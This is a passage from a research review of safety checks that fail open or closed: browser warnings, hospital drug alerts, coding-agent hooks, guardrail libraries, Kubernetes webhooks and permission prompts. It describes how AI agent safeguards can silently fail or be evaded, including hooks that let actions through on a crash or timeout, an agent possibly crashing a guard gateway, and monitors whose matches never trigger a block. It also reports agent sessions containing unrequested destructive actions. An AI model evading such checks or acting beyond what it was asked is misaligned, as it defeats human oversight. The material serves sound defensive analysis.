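It is less clear whether the new warning made people safer. Felt and her colleagues didn't know which warnings came from real attacks, and if nearly all were false alarms, most of the additional people who turned back were giving up on a harmless page. Some may also have opened the page in another browser, as the workaround theory predicts, but the researchers couldn't measure this. They did monitor Chrome's help pages and saw no complaints from people who couldn't find the link.

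The second experiment tested how long the browser should remember that someone has dismissed a warning. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted systems that remember an earlier approval, but asking again every time makes the warning more tiresome. Weinberger and Felt, in *A Week to Remember* (2016), randomly assigned Chrome users to six different policies and collected data on 1.6 million warnings. People heeded 56% of warnings when Chrome remembered the decision only until the browser closed, 70% when it remembered for a week, and 75% when it remembered for three months.

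Storing people's decisions for longer also had a drawback. Weinberger and Felt measured the "regret rate", which is how often people who had once dismissed a warning turned back when they saw it again. It was 16% when Chrome stored the decision only until the browser was closed, 21% when it stored it for a week and 26% for three months. Some of these people had presumably made a mistake the first time, and a longer storage period delays their chance to correct it. Google chose one week.

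Part of the increase in the share of warnings heeded is probably arithmetic. Suppose ten people see one warning each and turn back, while an eleventh opens the same badly configured site every day for 28 days and always continues. If the browser warns that person every day, it shows 38 warnings in total and people heed 26% of them. If it warns them once a week, it shows 14 and people heed 71%, even though nobody has become more careful. But the eleventh person sees 24 fewer pointless warnings and may take the next unfamiliar one more seriously.

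### A nearly hard stop in a hospital

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of a much stronger check. Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues had published the trial the year before. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, is much more likely to cause bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. At two hospitals in Philadelphia, the researchers changed the prescribing software so that it blocked an order for either drug if the patient was already on the other.

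Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it only by a deliberately inconvenient route. They had to phone the pharmacy or, for the antibiotic, state that the patient needed it to prevent a certain kind of pneumonia. Clinicians made that statement only seven times.

The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the new alert or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk. The trial therefore compared the block with a phone call, not an ordinary pop-up warning. Only 55 clinicians triggered the alert, 194 times in total, while 45 in the other group placed orders that would have triggered it 148 times. After 57.2% of the alerts, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the other group.

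This is a large effect, although the ten-minute measure doesn't show what the patients took later that day. The alert worked best in the first three months and then became steadily less effective, but the two groups still differed when the trial ended.

The trial ended early, after about six months, because four patients in the alert group had gone without a drug they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. The orders that triggered the alert involved 52 patients, so if all four were among them, the block delayed necessary treatment for about one in 13. The records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospitals' ethics board still stopped the trial. The board had at first doubted that the trial was ethical, because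 it was so sure the alert would work that it didn't want to withhold it from the control group.

The workaround theory predicts that a hard stop may do harm, and this one did, although nobody evaded it. The wording of the alert may have contributed. Clinicians ordering warfarin saw an instruction to discontinue the antibiotic first, and the alert described an exception for urgent need only for the antibiotic. A block that made it easier to indicate that a patient needed both drugs might have caused fewer delays, but it would have been easier to dismiss.

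Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether the alert did more good than harm, because nobody had counted the bleeding it prevented. The board could identify the four patients whose treatment was delayed, but not those who would have bled without the alert. Even a careful committee may therefore be quicker to remove a check that blocks too much than one that misses too much. The hospitals went back to having pharmacists phone, and according to Strom about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

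### Who controls the check

The experiments give good evidence that repetition and false alarms weaken warnings, and that a hard-to-override stop changes behaviour but can harm people it stops wrongly. They can't show whether organisations later weaken their checks, because researchers controlled the settings in nearly every experiment. Yan's participants wrote their own rules, but only once, before any interruptions in the simulated day. The drift theory is about what happens after months of interruptions, when a manager with a deadline can change the setting.

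The experiments also tested only checks that were running. Dixon and his colleagues came closest to testing a broken one, but they warned their students about it. To test the drift theory directly, researchers could assign some software teams to a check that fails open and others to one that fails closed, expose both groups to the same outages, and record a year later which teams had changed the setting and what had gone through unchecked.

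## What software does by default when a safety check fails

Developers of a safety check have to decide what happens when it breaks, and many publish their decision, sometimes with a reason. Their documentation is good evidence of what they chose, but weaker evidence of what the software does in practice, and it can't show whether users keep the default.

### Scripts that guard coding agents

Claude Code lets users attach *hooks*, usually small scripts that run at set moments, such as just before the agent runs a command. A hook can block deletions, reformat a file or show a notification. Each script ends with an exit code, a number that indicates how the run went. As Anthropic explains, code 0 means success, and the action continues unless the script printed a decision to block it. Code 2 blocks the action. After any other code, the action normally goes ahead and the user sees an error notice.

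If a script prints "forbidden" and exits with code 1, the action still goes ahead. This surprises people because Unix programs conventionally use code 1 to report failure. The action also goes ahead if the script crashes, doesn't exist, or exits with code 0 but prints a garbled decision.

Most hooks have ten minutes to finish. After that, Claude Code cancels the script, discards its output and lets the command continue, so the user has waited ten minutes without getting the check. The command must still pass Claude Code's ordinary permission rules, which may ask a person to approve it. But if someone wrote the hook because those rules allowed too much, the timeout removes the protection they added.

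From version 2.1.295, users can set "onFailure" to "block", which makes all of these failures stop the action. Anthropic suggests testing the setting by leaving the script out and asking the agent to list some files, which Claude Code refuses to do only when the setting is on. The setting doesn't affect hooks that run when an agent is about to finish. Blocking at that point sends the agent back to work, and since it can't repair a hook that won't run, it might otherwise keep working indefinitely.

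Programmers who build agents with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit of ready-made components, can write a check as a function inside their own program. If a check that runs before a tool call times out, the kit blocks the call. If the check crashes, the call goes ahead by default, though since November 2026 programmers have been able to change this. The kit also blocks a user's prompt when a check on it times out, because, according to Anthropic, the function may be a policy gate "that must not fail open". That reason seems to apply equally to a crash.

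On Windows, the default can depend on what other software is installed. A hook that runs in PowerShell, Windows's own command language, can block a command when the hook fails. If someone then installs Git for Windows and Claude Code finds the command shell that comes with it, the same hook no longer blocks commands when it fails, unless the user has set "onFailure".

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, uses the same exit codes and also fails open, according to Cursor's *Hooks*. Users can set "failClosed" on any security-critical hook. Complaints on Cursor's forum come from both directions, though each is one user's account. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a user's script tried to block "git push", which publishes code, but its output wasn't in a valid format and Cursor ran the command. The script had pasted the command's text into its output, so a stray quotation mark in a command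 could probably have disabled the check. Someone apparently on Cursor's staff replied, agreeing that failing open was "the wrong default" for security hooks.

In *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, a user objects that by May 2026 Cursor had begun blocking actions when a script returned an empty answer, which it used to accept. *Agent Shell hard-locks* describes a fault inside Cursor that, combined with a fail-closed hook, left an agent unable to run any command. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a user who had also set "failClosed" reports that Cursor never started the hook, so the setting had no effect.

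### Strict settings that let actions through

DefenseClaw, Cisco's guard for coding agents, sends each action to a sidecar called the gateway, which returns a verdict. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes one setting for when the gateway gives an unusable answer and another for when it gives none. Both settings default to failing open. Cisco's reason is that stopping a developer's tool because a sidecar restarted is "worse UX [user experience] than a brief observability gap".

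| Where the agent runs | Gateway gives an unusable answer | Gateway is down or reports an internal error |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's laptop | Let the action through | Let the action through |
| An automated build machine | Let the action through | Let the action through |
| A live system for one customer, best-effort | Let the action through | Let the action through |
| A live system for one customer, strict | Block | Let the action through |
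| A regulated system for several customers | Block | Block |

Even the "strict" system for one customer lets every command through while the gateway is down. An agent running on the same machine might be able to avoid the check by crashing the gateway. Cisco's reason is persuasive for a five-second restart, but much less so for a weekend-long outage.

DefenseClaw also has an older setting for each coding tool that defaults to "closed", but Cisco warns that the hook scripts ignore it. An administrator who sees it in the settings file could easily conclude that the system fails closed when it actually fails open. Anthropic guards against a similar mistake in its Agent SDK. If a programmer asks for blocking on failure and the installed version of Claude Code doesn't support it, the program Anthropic supplies stops at startup with an error.

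The name given to a default can also be misleading. The software-security company Mend publishes a library of guardrails, which are checks on the text going into and out of a language model. If a guardrail crashes, the library carries on by default. Mend's *Error handling* calls this "fail-safe", a term that is ambiguous, as NIST's definition showed earlier. The library marks the result as a failed execution but also reports that no rule was triggered, so an application that checks only whether a rule was triggered can't distinguish a crashed guardrail from harmless text. Programmers can choose a strict mode that raises an error instead.

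Two plugins from the GitHub account cdot65 have opposite defaults when a safety scan fails. Both send text to Prisma AIRS, a scanning service from the security company Palo Alto Networks, though neither plugin comes from Palo Alto itself. The plugin for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, blocks when a scan fails, according to cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide*. The plugin for Cursor lets everything through, even when its own settings file is missing. Both use the same scanner, so its technical limits can't explain the difference. For the Cursor plugin, cdot65's *Design Decisions* calls scanning "a guardrail, not a gate" and says it is "unacceptable" to block a developer because of an infrastructure fault.

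cdot65 also doesn't let users set the OpenClaw plugin to fail closed in "probabilistic" mode, in which the language model decides whether to request a scan. If the model skips the scan during an outage, there is no failed scan to trigger a block.

### Filters that miss their turn

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, with a filter for violence, sexual content and other harmful material. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without it. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the reply then arrives with the usual success code and an error entry indicating that the content was not filtered. Microsoft advises developers to check for that entry, leaving them to decide whether their applications should withhold unfiltered replies.

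An application can miss a filter error by looking for it under the wrong name. In 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* gave the name as "content_filter_result", while the 2026 page has "content_filter_results". Whether Microsoft changed the service or corrected the page, a program that searches for a name the service doesn't use will find no error and treat the text as filtered. It would be safer for the program to require a message confirming that the filter ran, and to treat a missing message as a failure.

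While its filter is working, Azure is stricter by default, holding back each chunk of a reply until the filter has passed it. Customers can instead choose an "Asynchronous Filter", which shows text at once and reports a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, so readers may see harmful text before the application can remove it. In 2024 this option was in preview and open only to customers Microsoft had approved. Microsoft's *Content streaming* now lists it as available to all customers, and recommends the default for public chatbots in regulated industries and the asynchronous filter for uses such as internal development tools. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same two modes for Amazon Bedrock, where the default is also to check text before showing it.

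OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, has a looser default. To save time, it starts the agent and the check on the user's request at the same moment. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the agent may already have used tools by the time the check flags the request. A late check can still stop the rest of a text reply, but it can't undo a deletion the agent has already made. Developers can make the agent wait for the check by changing one setting.

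The kit also has checks that run before each tool call, but they don't cover its built-in tool for running shell commands. For shell commands, OpenAI offers an approval step that pauses the agent until someone answers. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends making the agent wait for the check when starting the agent first would be too costly or risky. For authorised cybersecurity work, it tells developers to fail closed if a review times out.

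### Older infrastructure

Under OpenTelemetry's specification, its libraries must not throw unhandled errors into a running program. They may fail at startup if they are badly configured, but after that they suppress errors and log them. The standard component for sending records in batches holds 2,048 by default and drops new ones when it is full. Such losses are acceptable when measuring page speed, but Claude Code also reports on its hooks through OpenTelemetry, so a company that counts hook failures this way could miss a failed check.

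For logs that serve as evidence, an optional enhancement to NIST's control AU-5 calls for a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a limited mode of operation when logging fails, unless the system has another way to keep its log. Windows has an option to halt when logging fails, but it is off by default. The limited mode deserves more attention than it gets, because an agent whose checker is down could still read files while the harness blocks it from changing anything.

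Kubernetes changed its default from failing open to failing closed. Before it accepts a change, it can send the request to an outside checker called an *admission webhook*. In the earlier test version of this feature, Kubernetes accepted the change by default if the checker didn't respond, a policy named "Ignore". The stable version, released in 2019, defaults to "Fail", which rejects the change. It also shortened the default wait from 30 seconds to 10, so that an unresponsive checker would delay people less, and made rules written for one version of Kubernetes's interface catch equivalent requests made through another.

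Failing closed can prevent the checker itself from restarting. If it runs on the cluster it guards and its last copy crashes, Kubernetes has to create a new copy. That is a change, so Kubernetes sends it to the checker for approval, receives no response and rejects it. An administrator then has to exempt the checker's own programs from the rule or remove the rule by hand.

OPA Gatekeeper, a popular policy checker that plugs into Kubernetes this way, sets its main check back to "Ignore" because, its makers say, they can't know how reliably it will run on somebody else's cluster. Gatekeeper also scans existing programs at intervals, so it can later report a violation that got in during an outage. One small check, which controls who may exempt part of a cluster from the rules, still fails closed. Otherwise, someone could use a short outage to create an exemption that outlasts it.

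### A check that fails when someone attacks it

The best-known argument against failing open comes from web browsers. When a thief steals the secret key behind a website's certificate, the issuer can revoke the certificate. For years, browsers checked for revocation by sending a request to the issuer, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), and accepted the certificate if no answer came. Browser makers chose this because hotel networks often block such requests until a guest signs in, and because an outage at one large issuer would have made all its customers' websites unreachable if browsers had required an answer.

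In 2012 Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, argued in a blog post, *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL*, that the check was worthless in this form. To use a stolen certificate, an attacker usually has to intercept the victim's connection, and can then also block the browser's query to the issuer. The browser will treat the missing reply as a network fault. Langley compared the check to a seat belt "that snaps when you crash". This is the extreme case of the earlier calculation, in which the check fails on every harmful action. The check could still catch an attacker who didn't think to block it, but it slowed browsing for everyone. Langley put the median time for a successful check at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second.

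Chrome stopped asking issuers in most cases whether a certificate had been revoked, and began receiving a list of important revoked certificates with its updates. The list covers far fewer certificates, but an attacker can't disable the check by blocking one request at the right moment.

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates to hundreds of millions of websites, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025. It gave privacy as its main reason, because each request revealed to the issuer which website somebody was visiting. It also wanted to stop running a service that had handled about 340 billion requests a month. Earlier that year it had ended support for "Must-Staple", a binding variant in which a website had to supply fresh proof that its certificate was still valid. Few sites used Must-Staple, and not every browser enforced it.

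Let's Encrypt has also introduced certificates that last only about six days. A browser can read the expiry date without contacting another server, so an attacker gains nothing by blocking messages, and a stolen certificate soon stops working. This design fails closed because the certificate expires on its own. The drawback is that the website's owner has less than a week to notice if automatic renewal breaks.

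### Checks that keep running without their evidence

All these settings require the software to detect that something has gone wrong. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) studies cases in which it doesn't. In one case, a detector in NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's toolkit for checking what language models write, searched the text for a forbidden pattern and correctly reported a match. The toolkit lacked the code that turns a match into a block, so it let the text through. Nothing crashed or timed out, so no setting for failing open or failing closed was triggered.

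Liao searched public code repositories for repairs of this kind of fault. He ran the code from before and after each candidate repair, with a harmless marker placed only where the repair should matter. He counted a case if the new version caught the marker and the old version missed it even though its monitor was running. He confirmed 18 cases in 11 groups of projects.

In five cases, the evidence was in data the monitor didn't read, such as a tool call nested inside another message. In five more, as with NeMo, the monitor produced a verdict that didn't lead to the right action. In four, the monitor had two descriptions of the same event and used the wrong one. In the last four, a new kind of input, such as images or live text, bypassed the check. Fourteen of the 18 cases affected a decision to block, interrupt or apply a rule. In seven of these, Liao saw the software's own action change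 after the repair, while the other seven relied on configured rules or, in one case, a simulated recipient.

These figures don't measure how common the problem is. Liao looked for faults that somebody had already found and repaired, and he excluded old versions that crashed visibly or failed closed. He confirmed no cases in a random batch of 55 accepted code changes. In a later search of 300 recent proposals, 27 matched his search terms. He confirmed one of those and left three undecided. He also didn't show that any of the 18 monitors had worked properly before it failed, so the study doesn't show that monitors decay over time.

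Software can pass its ordinary tests while its safety check is disconnected, as happened in five cases that Liao examined more closely. To catch this, a team has to feed in something the check should stop, confirm that the action doesn't happen, and repeat the test after each update.

A safety check can easily fail without leaving evidence. For example, a sample hook in the Agent SDK documentation blocks edits to files whose path ends in "/.env", where programmers often keep passwords. Anthropic points out that Windows writes paths with backslashes, so the hook blocks nothing there. On any system, the hook doesn't run if the agent changes the file through a shell command.

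### Which tools fail open

The table below compares the defaults. A dash in the last column means that the maker gives no reason beside the setting.

| Tool | What it checks or records | If the check breaks or is late | How to change this | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code hook scripts | An agent's actions | The action usually goes ahead | Set "onFailure" to "block" | — |
| Agent SDK functions | An agent's actions | A timeout blocks a tool call, but a crash doesn't | Set "onFailure" to "block" | For timeouts on prompts, the function may be a policy gate |
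| Cursor hooks | An agent's actions | The action goes ahead | Set "failClosed" to true | — |
| DefenseClaw | Prompts and tool calls | The action goes ahead | Change two separate settings | A sidecar restart shouldn't stop a developer's tool |
| Mend's library | Text going into and out of a model | The request continues | Set "raise_guardrail_errors" to true | An error isn't a safety violation |
| Prisma AIRS plugin for OpenClaw | Messages and tool calls | The plugin blocks | Set "fail_closed" to false | Security before availability |
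| Prisma AIRS plugin for Cursor | Prompts and replies | The text goes through | No setting described | Infrastructure faults shouldn't block developers |
| Azure OpenAI filter | Prompts and replies | The request completes unfiltered | Have the application look for the error entry | — |
| OpenTelemetry | Measurements and traces | The application loses data and carries on | Supply a custom error handler | Monitoring shouldn't disturb the application |
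| Windows security log | Security events | Windows carries on | Switch on the option to halt | — |
| Kubernetes admission webhooks | Changes to a cluster | Kubernetes rejects the change | Set "failurePolicy" to "Ignore" | — |
| OPA Gatekeeper | Changes to a cluster | The change goes ahead | Set "failurePolicy" to "Fail" | The makers can't know how reliably it will run |
| Browsers' OCSP checks | Revoked certificates | The browser accepts the certificate | Chrome replaced them with a list | Outages and hotel sign-in pages |

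Most of these tools fail open, including several that guard against serious harm, as the drift theory predicts. But the products were hand-picked, so the count doesn't show how often software in general fails open. It is also little evidence for or against the workaround theory, which is mainly about what users do with a default after they have used it for a while.

Cisco and cdot65 defend failing open because failing closed would stop a developer's work, but neither estimates how much harm might get through. This is the pressure described by the drift theory, and it already affects the makers' choice of default. Gatekeeper has a better reason, because an unreliable checker that fails closed could prevent repairs to the cluster it protects. Failing open is also defensible for hooks, since Claude Code and Cursor can't tell whether a user's script guards a database or adjusts the spacing in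 a file, and a crashed formatter shouldn't stop work. Yet admission webhooks also serve many purposes, and Kubernetes makes them fail closed by default.

Defaults have moved in both directions. Kubernetes moved towards failing closed and has kept that default for seven years, which counts against any version of the drift theory in which softening is inevitable. In November 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's auto mode so that, for some users, it asks or refuses when its server can't check a command. But Microsoft opened its asynchronous filter to more customers, and Cloudflare and Google Cloud said after outages that they would make some of their checks fail open.

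When makers of AI tools have become stricter, they have mostly added an option and left the default unchanged. A guard written for Claude Code before version 2.1.295 still fails open unless its owner has since learned about the stricter setting and turned it on.

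## Records of silenced alerts, suppressed warnings and approved prompts

The maker of a safety check chooses its default, but users can dismiss its warnings, write exceptions or switch it off. Many of these actions leave a trace in source code, settings files or hospital logs, so researchers can count them without relying on anyone's memory. The records show how often people bypass a check, but seldom why they did it or whether the action that followed did any harm.

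### Suppressed warnings in source code

A *static analyser* reads source code without running it and warns about possible faults. Programmers often run one with every build, so a warning that nobody acts on keeps coming back. A programmer can silence it by writing a suppression. For Pylint, an analyser for Python, this is a comment such as "pylint: disable=invalid-name" on the line concerned. The same comment at the top of a file silences that kind of warning throughout the file. Some analysers also accept a settings file in which a team lists warnings to ignore.

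Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, counted 7,357 suppression comments in 46 popular Python projects, or about one for every six files. Fourteen projects had none, while one had 3,200. More than a third of the comments silenced warnings about conventions such as naming. Only 39 silenced warnings about security, though the analysis tool, Pylint, isn't mainly for security. The count excludes warnings filtered through settings files, which 26 of the projects used.

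Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, examined 1,425 Java projects that use the analyser FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs. They found suppressions in the settings files of 168 projects and in the code of 91. Twenty projects had both, so only about one in six suppressed any warnings. That could mean most teams fix what the analyser finds, or that they never look at the results.

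The two studies report different shares of suppressions that silence false alarms. Liargkovas and colleagues read the code behind about 700 suppressions and found a share of 5% for settings files and 4% for suppressions written in the code. Hu and colleagues found 34.4% among the suppressed warnings whose reasons they investigated. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. Liargkovas and colleagues counted a false positive only if the analyser had misread the code. They called a warning "unactionable" if the analyser had recognised a pattern correctly but its advice didn't fit the case, or if the warning concerned test code or automatically generated files. Many programmers would call those false alarms too, and including them raises the share to 73% for settings files and 66% for suppressions in the code.

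In the other 27% and 34%, programmers silenced correct warnings that they had put off fixing. Of the 116 such cases in the code, 96 would have been easy to fix. In Hu's sample, more than half of the warnings came from students' course projects, where they had to justify every warning they left alone. In the open-source Python projects, 31% of the suppressed warnings were false alarms. For another 49%, the programmers agreed with the warning but decided not to act on it, usually because their project followed its own style.

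Most suppressions therefore look reasonable when written, but they stay in place while the code around them changes. Hu and colleagues studied ten of the Python projects in detail and found that 952 of the 1,873 suppressions (50.8%) silenced nothing. A programmer may, for example, rename a badly named class and forget to delete the comment that suppressed the warning. In 99 cases, the suppression used an old name for a warning that Pylint's developers had renamed. The share of useless suppressions ranged from 3 of 104 in one project to 136 of 138 in another.

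A leftover suppression does no harm until somebody adds a fault it covers. In one test file, a comment on line 15 at first silenced three warnings. Programmers later added code that would have set off 56 more, all at least 264 lines further down, and Pylint reported none of them. Hu and colleagues confirmed 59 cases of this general kind among the 1,537 suppressions whose history they followed, or about 4%. In 36 of the 59, different people edited the file when the suppression was added and when it hid the new warnings. The two changes were 231 days apart on average. The true number is probably higher, because the method detects only a rise in the number of silenced warnings, so it misses a new fault that replaces an old one.

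A narrower suppression reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an AI agent that fixes the code behind warnings from the analyser SonarQube, or suppresses the warnings it classifies as false alarms. The agent can write a comment that silences every warning on one line, or an annotation that silences one rule throughout a method or class. Its developers tell the model to prefer the comment, because an annotation may hide faults in code added later. But the comment also hides any other fault on its line, including a more serious one.

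People rarely look for old suppressions. Hu and colleagues inspected 23 code changes that removed suppressions, and in nine the programmer did so while changing the code for another reason. Pylint can list suppressions that do nothing, but the option is off by default. Cobbs (2026), in *RFR*, proposes that the Java compiler warn about such suppressions, and his list of changes includes an entry that suppresses some of the new warnings.

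A check can allow suppressions and still be binding. In *Suppressions of Suppressions*, the programmer Abramov (2025) wants a failed analysis to block the release. He would let anyone who is sure a rule is wrong suppress it, but another person would review the suppression. Neither Hu's team nor Liargkovas's measured how often projects work this way.

### Permission prompts for coding agents

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which are soft stops. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic doesn't say whether it measured both figures the same way, so the rise may not be real.

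Many users also avoid prompts by writing standing rules that let some shell commands run without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had such a rule, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A rule can be narrow, such as one that allows only a code formatter. But 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program written in a language such as Python. Anthropic regards the two as essentially equivalent, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, about 1.5% of users have only narrow rules.

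Beyond these rules, 62% of users have at some point used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that people still see, and they must let through a higher share of all commands.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work between the user's request and the agent's next stop.

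Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. The reasons for the interruptions support this only in part. In 32% of cases the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These are mostly complaints about the quality of the work. Watching also doesn't make the agent wait, so the user may step in too late to prevent a deletion.

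The comparison also mixes the effect of experience with differences between people. It covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

Both the drift theory and the workaround theory predict this pattern, so it doesn't help us decide between them. But the records show that in a large share of sessions, the prompt is no longer a check, however well it is worded.

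### Overridden drug alerts

Hospitals have kept such records for much longer. Their prescribing software warns clinicians when, for example, a patient is allergic to a drug or already takes another that interacts with it. Clinicians can override most of these warnings. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, from 46.2% to 96.2%.

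More recent figures are near the top of that range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) reports that physicians at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts, and notes that override rates have stayed high for 20 years. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) reports 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million prescribed medications at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians overrode 95% of the alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%. For inpatients, there were 323 alerts for every 100 medications, or about three per medication.

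Logs can also overstate how often clinicians follow alerts. A doctor may cancel an order when the alert appears and place the same order again an hour later. A hospital that records only the first click would count that alert as a success. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counts it as an override if the doctor reorders within 48 hours, and notes that many physicians did reorder.

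### When overriding is the right decision

A clinician who overrides an alert that needs no action has done the right thing, so these rates don't measure carelessness. To find out how often this happens, researchers have pharmacists or physicians review patients' records and judge whether each override was appropriate. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

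An outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues (2014), summarised by Poly and colleagues, shows how misleading the override rate can be. The last column below is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers considered wrong.

| What the alert was about | Share overridden | Share of overrides that were appropriate | Share of all alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's allergies | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
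| An interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
| A duplicate of a drug already prescribed | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |
| The patient's kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |
| The patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48% |
| A drug outside the preferred list | 85.0% | 57% | 37% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but their overrides were usually right for allergy alerts and usually wrong for kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at the override rate might make both alerts harder to dismiss, which would mostly obstruct correct decisions about allergies.

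Judgements about whether an override was appropriate depend heavily on the reviewers, however. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians treating inpatients at a 793-bed teaching hospital overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicates. Reviewers judged 62% of the interaction overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in the outpatient study. Slight and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, also studied outpatients between 2009 and 2011, but considered 68.2% of interaction overrides appropriate. Several researchers worked on both outpatient studies. The difference between 12% and 68.2% is too large for clinicians' behaviour alone to explain.

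Slight and colleagues examined eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode interaction alerts most often, a sample that should have looked bad. Of the 158 overrides they judged inappropriate, 45 exposed patients to a sharp fall in blood pressure and 26 to heart damage.

Clinicians often have information that the alert doesn't take into account. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found that clinicians' odds of accepting an interaction alert were about one thirty-third as high if the patient had taken the drug before. Past tolerance is a sensible reason to continue, and reviewers often accept it. But it can also mislead people, as it did Hollnagel's saw operator. Poly and colleagues describe a patient who had previously reacted to the antibiotic vancomycin. The clinician overrode the alert on the grounds that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble,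 and the patient developed a rash.

Another common reason is "will monitor", which moves the safety check to a later time. Poly and colleagues point out that nobody had confirmed that the monitoring took place. An older study, *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (Grizzle, Mahmood and Ko, 2007), found that more than 70% of overrides involved critical interactions and that 53% of providers gave no clinical justification. Without a recorded justification, nobody can check the decision from the log alone, though a busy doctor may have had a good reason and not typed it.

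Alerts can fail even when most overrides are right. In a hospital study by Zenziper Straichman and colleagues that Poly and colleagues include, prescribers overrode 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers considered 84.5% of the overrides appropriate. If the reviewed overrides were typical, then out of 1,000 alerts the prescribers rightly overrode 813, wrongly overrode 149 and heeded 38. Even if they were right to heed all 38, they heeded only about one in five of the 187 alerts they should have.

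The same calculation gives a better result for the clinics that Slight and colleagues studied, where somebody had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Clinicians there accepted 40% of interaction alerts. If they were right to accept all of these and the sampled overrides were typical, they acted on about two thirds of the alerts that mattered. This fits the workaround theory's claim that people pay more attention to a check that bothers them less. The support is weak because the two studies covered different kinds of alert and used different reviewers.

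Inappropriate overrides appear to harm patients. An intensive-care study summarised by Poly and colleagues found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Hospitals therefore have good reason to reduce inappropriate overrides, but the total number of overrides is a poor measure of whether they have done so.

### What an approval rate can show

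The same caution applies to the 97% of prompts that Claude Code's users approve. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. In a separate study, Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million actions by agents that other companies built on its public interface, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Those agents do more varied work than Claude Code, and an irreversible action isn't necessarily harmful, but the figure suggests that few actions call for a refusal.

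An approval rate doesn't show how many harmful commands users stop. Users who approve 97% of prompts reject 30 in every 1,000. If five of those 1,000 prompts are for harmful commands, the 30 rejections could include all five or none. Measuring how many users stop requires knowing which commands are harmful, as Anthropic did in its experiment with paid testers, who blocked 13.6% of the dangerous ones. At that rate, users would stop fewer than one of the five on average.

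Manual approval also lets harmful actions through in real sessions. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of those in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the rate for ordinary sessions is unknown, though presumably much lower.

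Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval before larger tasks, 13 times the rate for permission prompts. This is the best evidence that they haven't simply stopped reading, since the same people may well be answering both. Reading a plan can save the user an afternoon because it describes the whole task before the agent has done the work, whereas a permission prompt concerns one command, and there may be dozens or hundreds of them in a day.

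But rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes. A user may reject one because it uses the wrong library or puts the steps in an awkward order. The 39% therefore shows that people review plans closely enough to disagree with them, but not that they would notice a dangerous step. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the rejected plans would have caused harm. Asking people to approve plans instead of commands would probably get more of their attention, but developers would still need another check to stop a command that departs from the approved plan.

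## What surveys and interviews say about security checks in software teams

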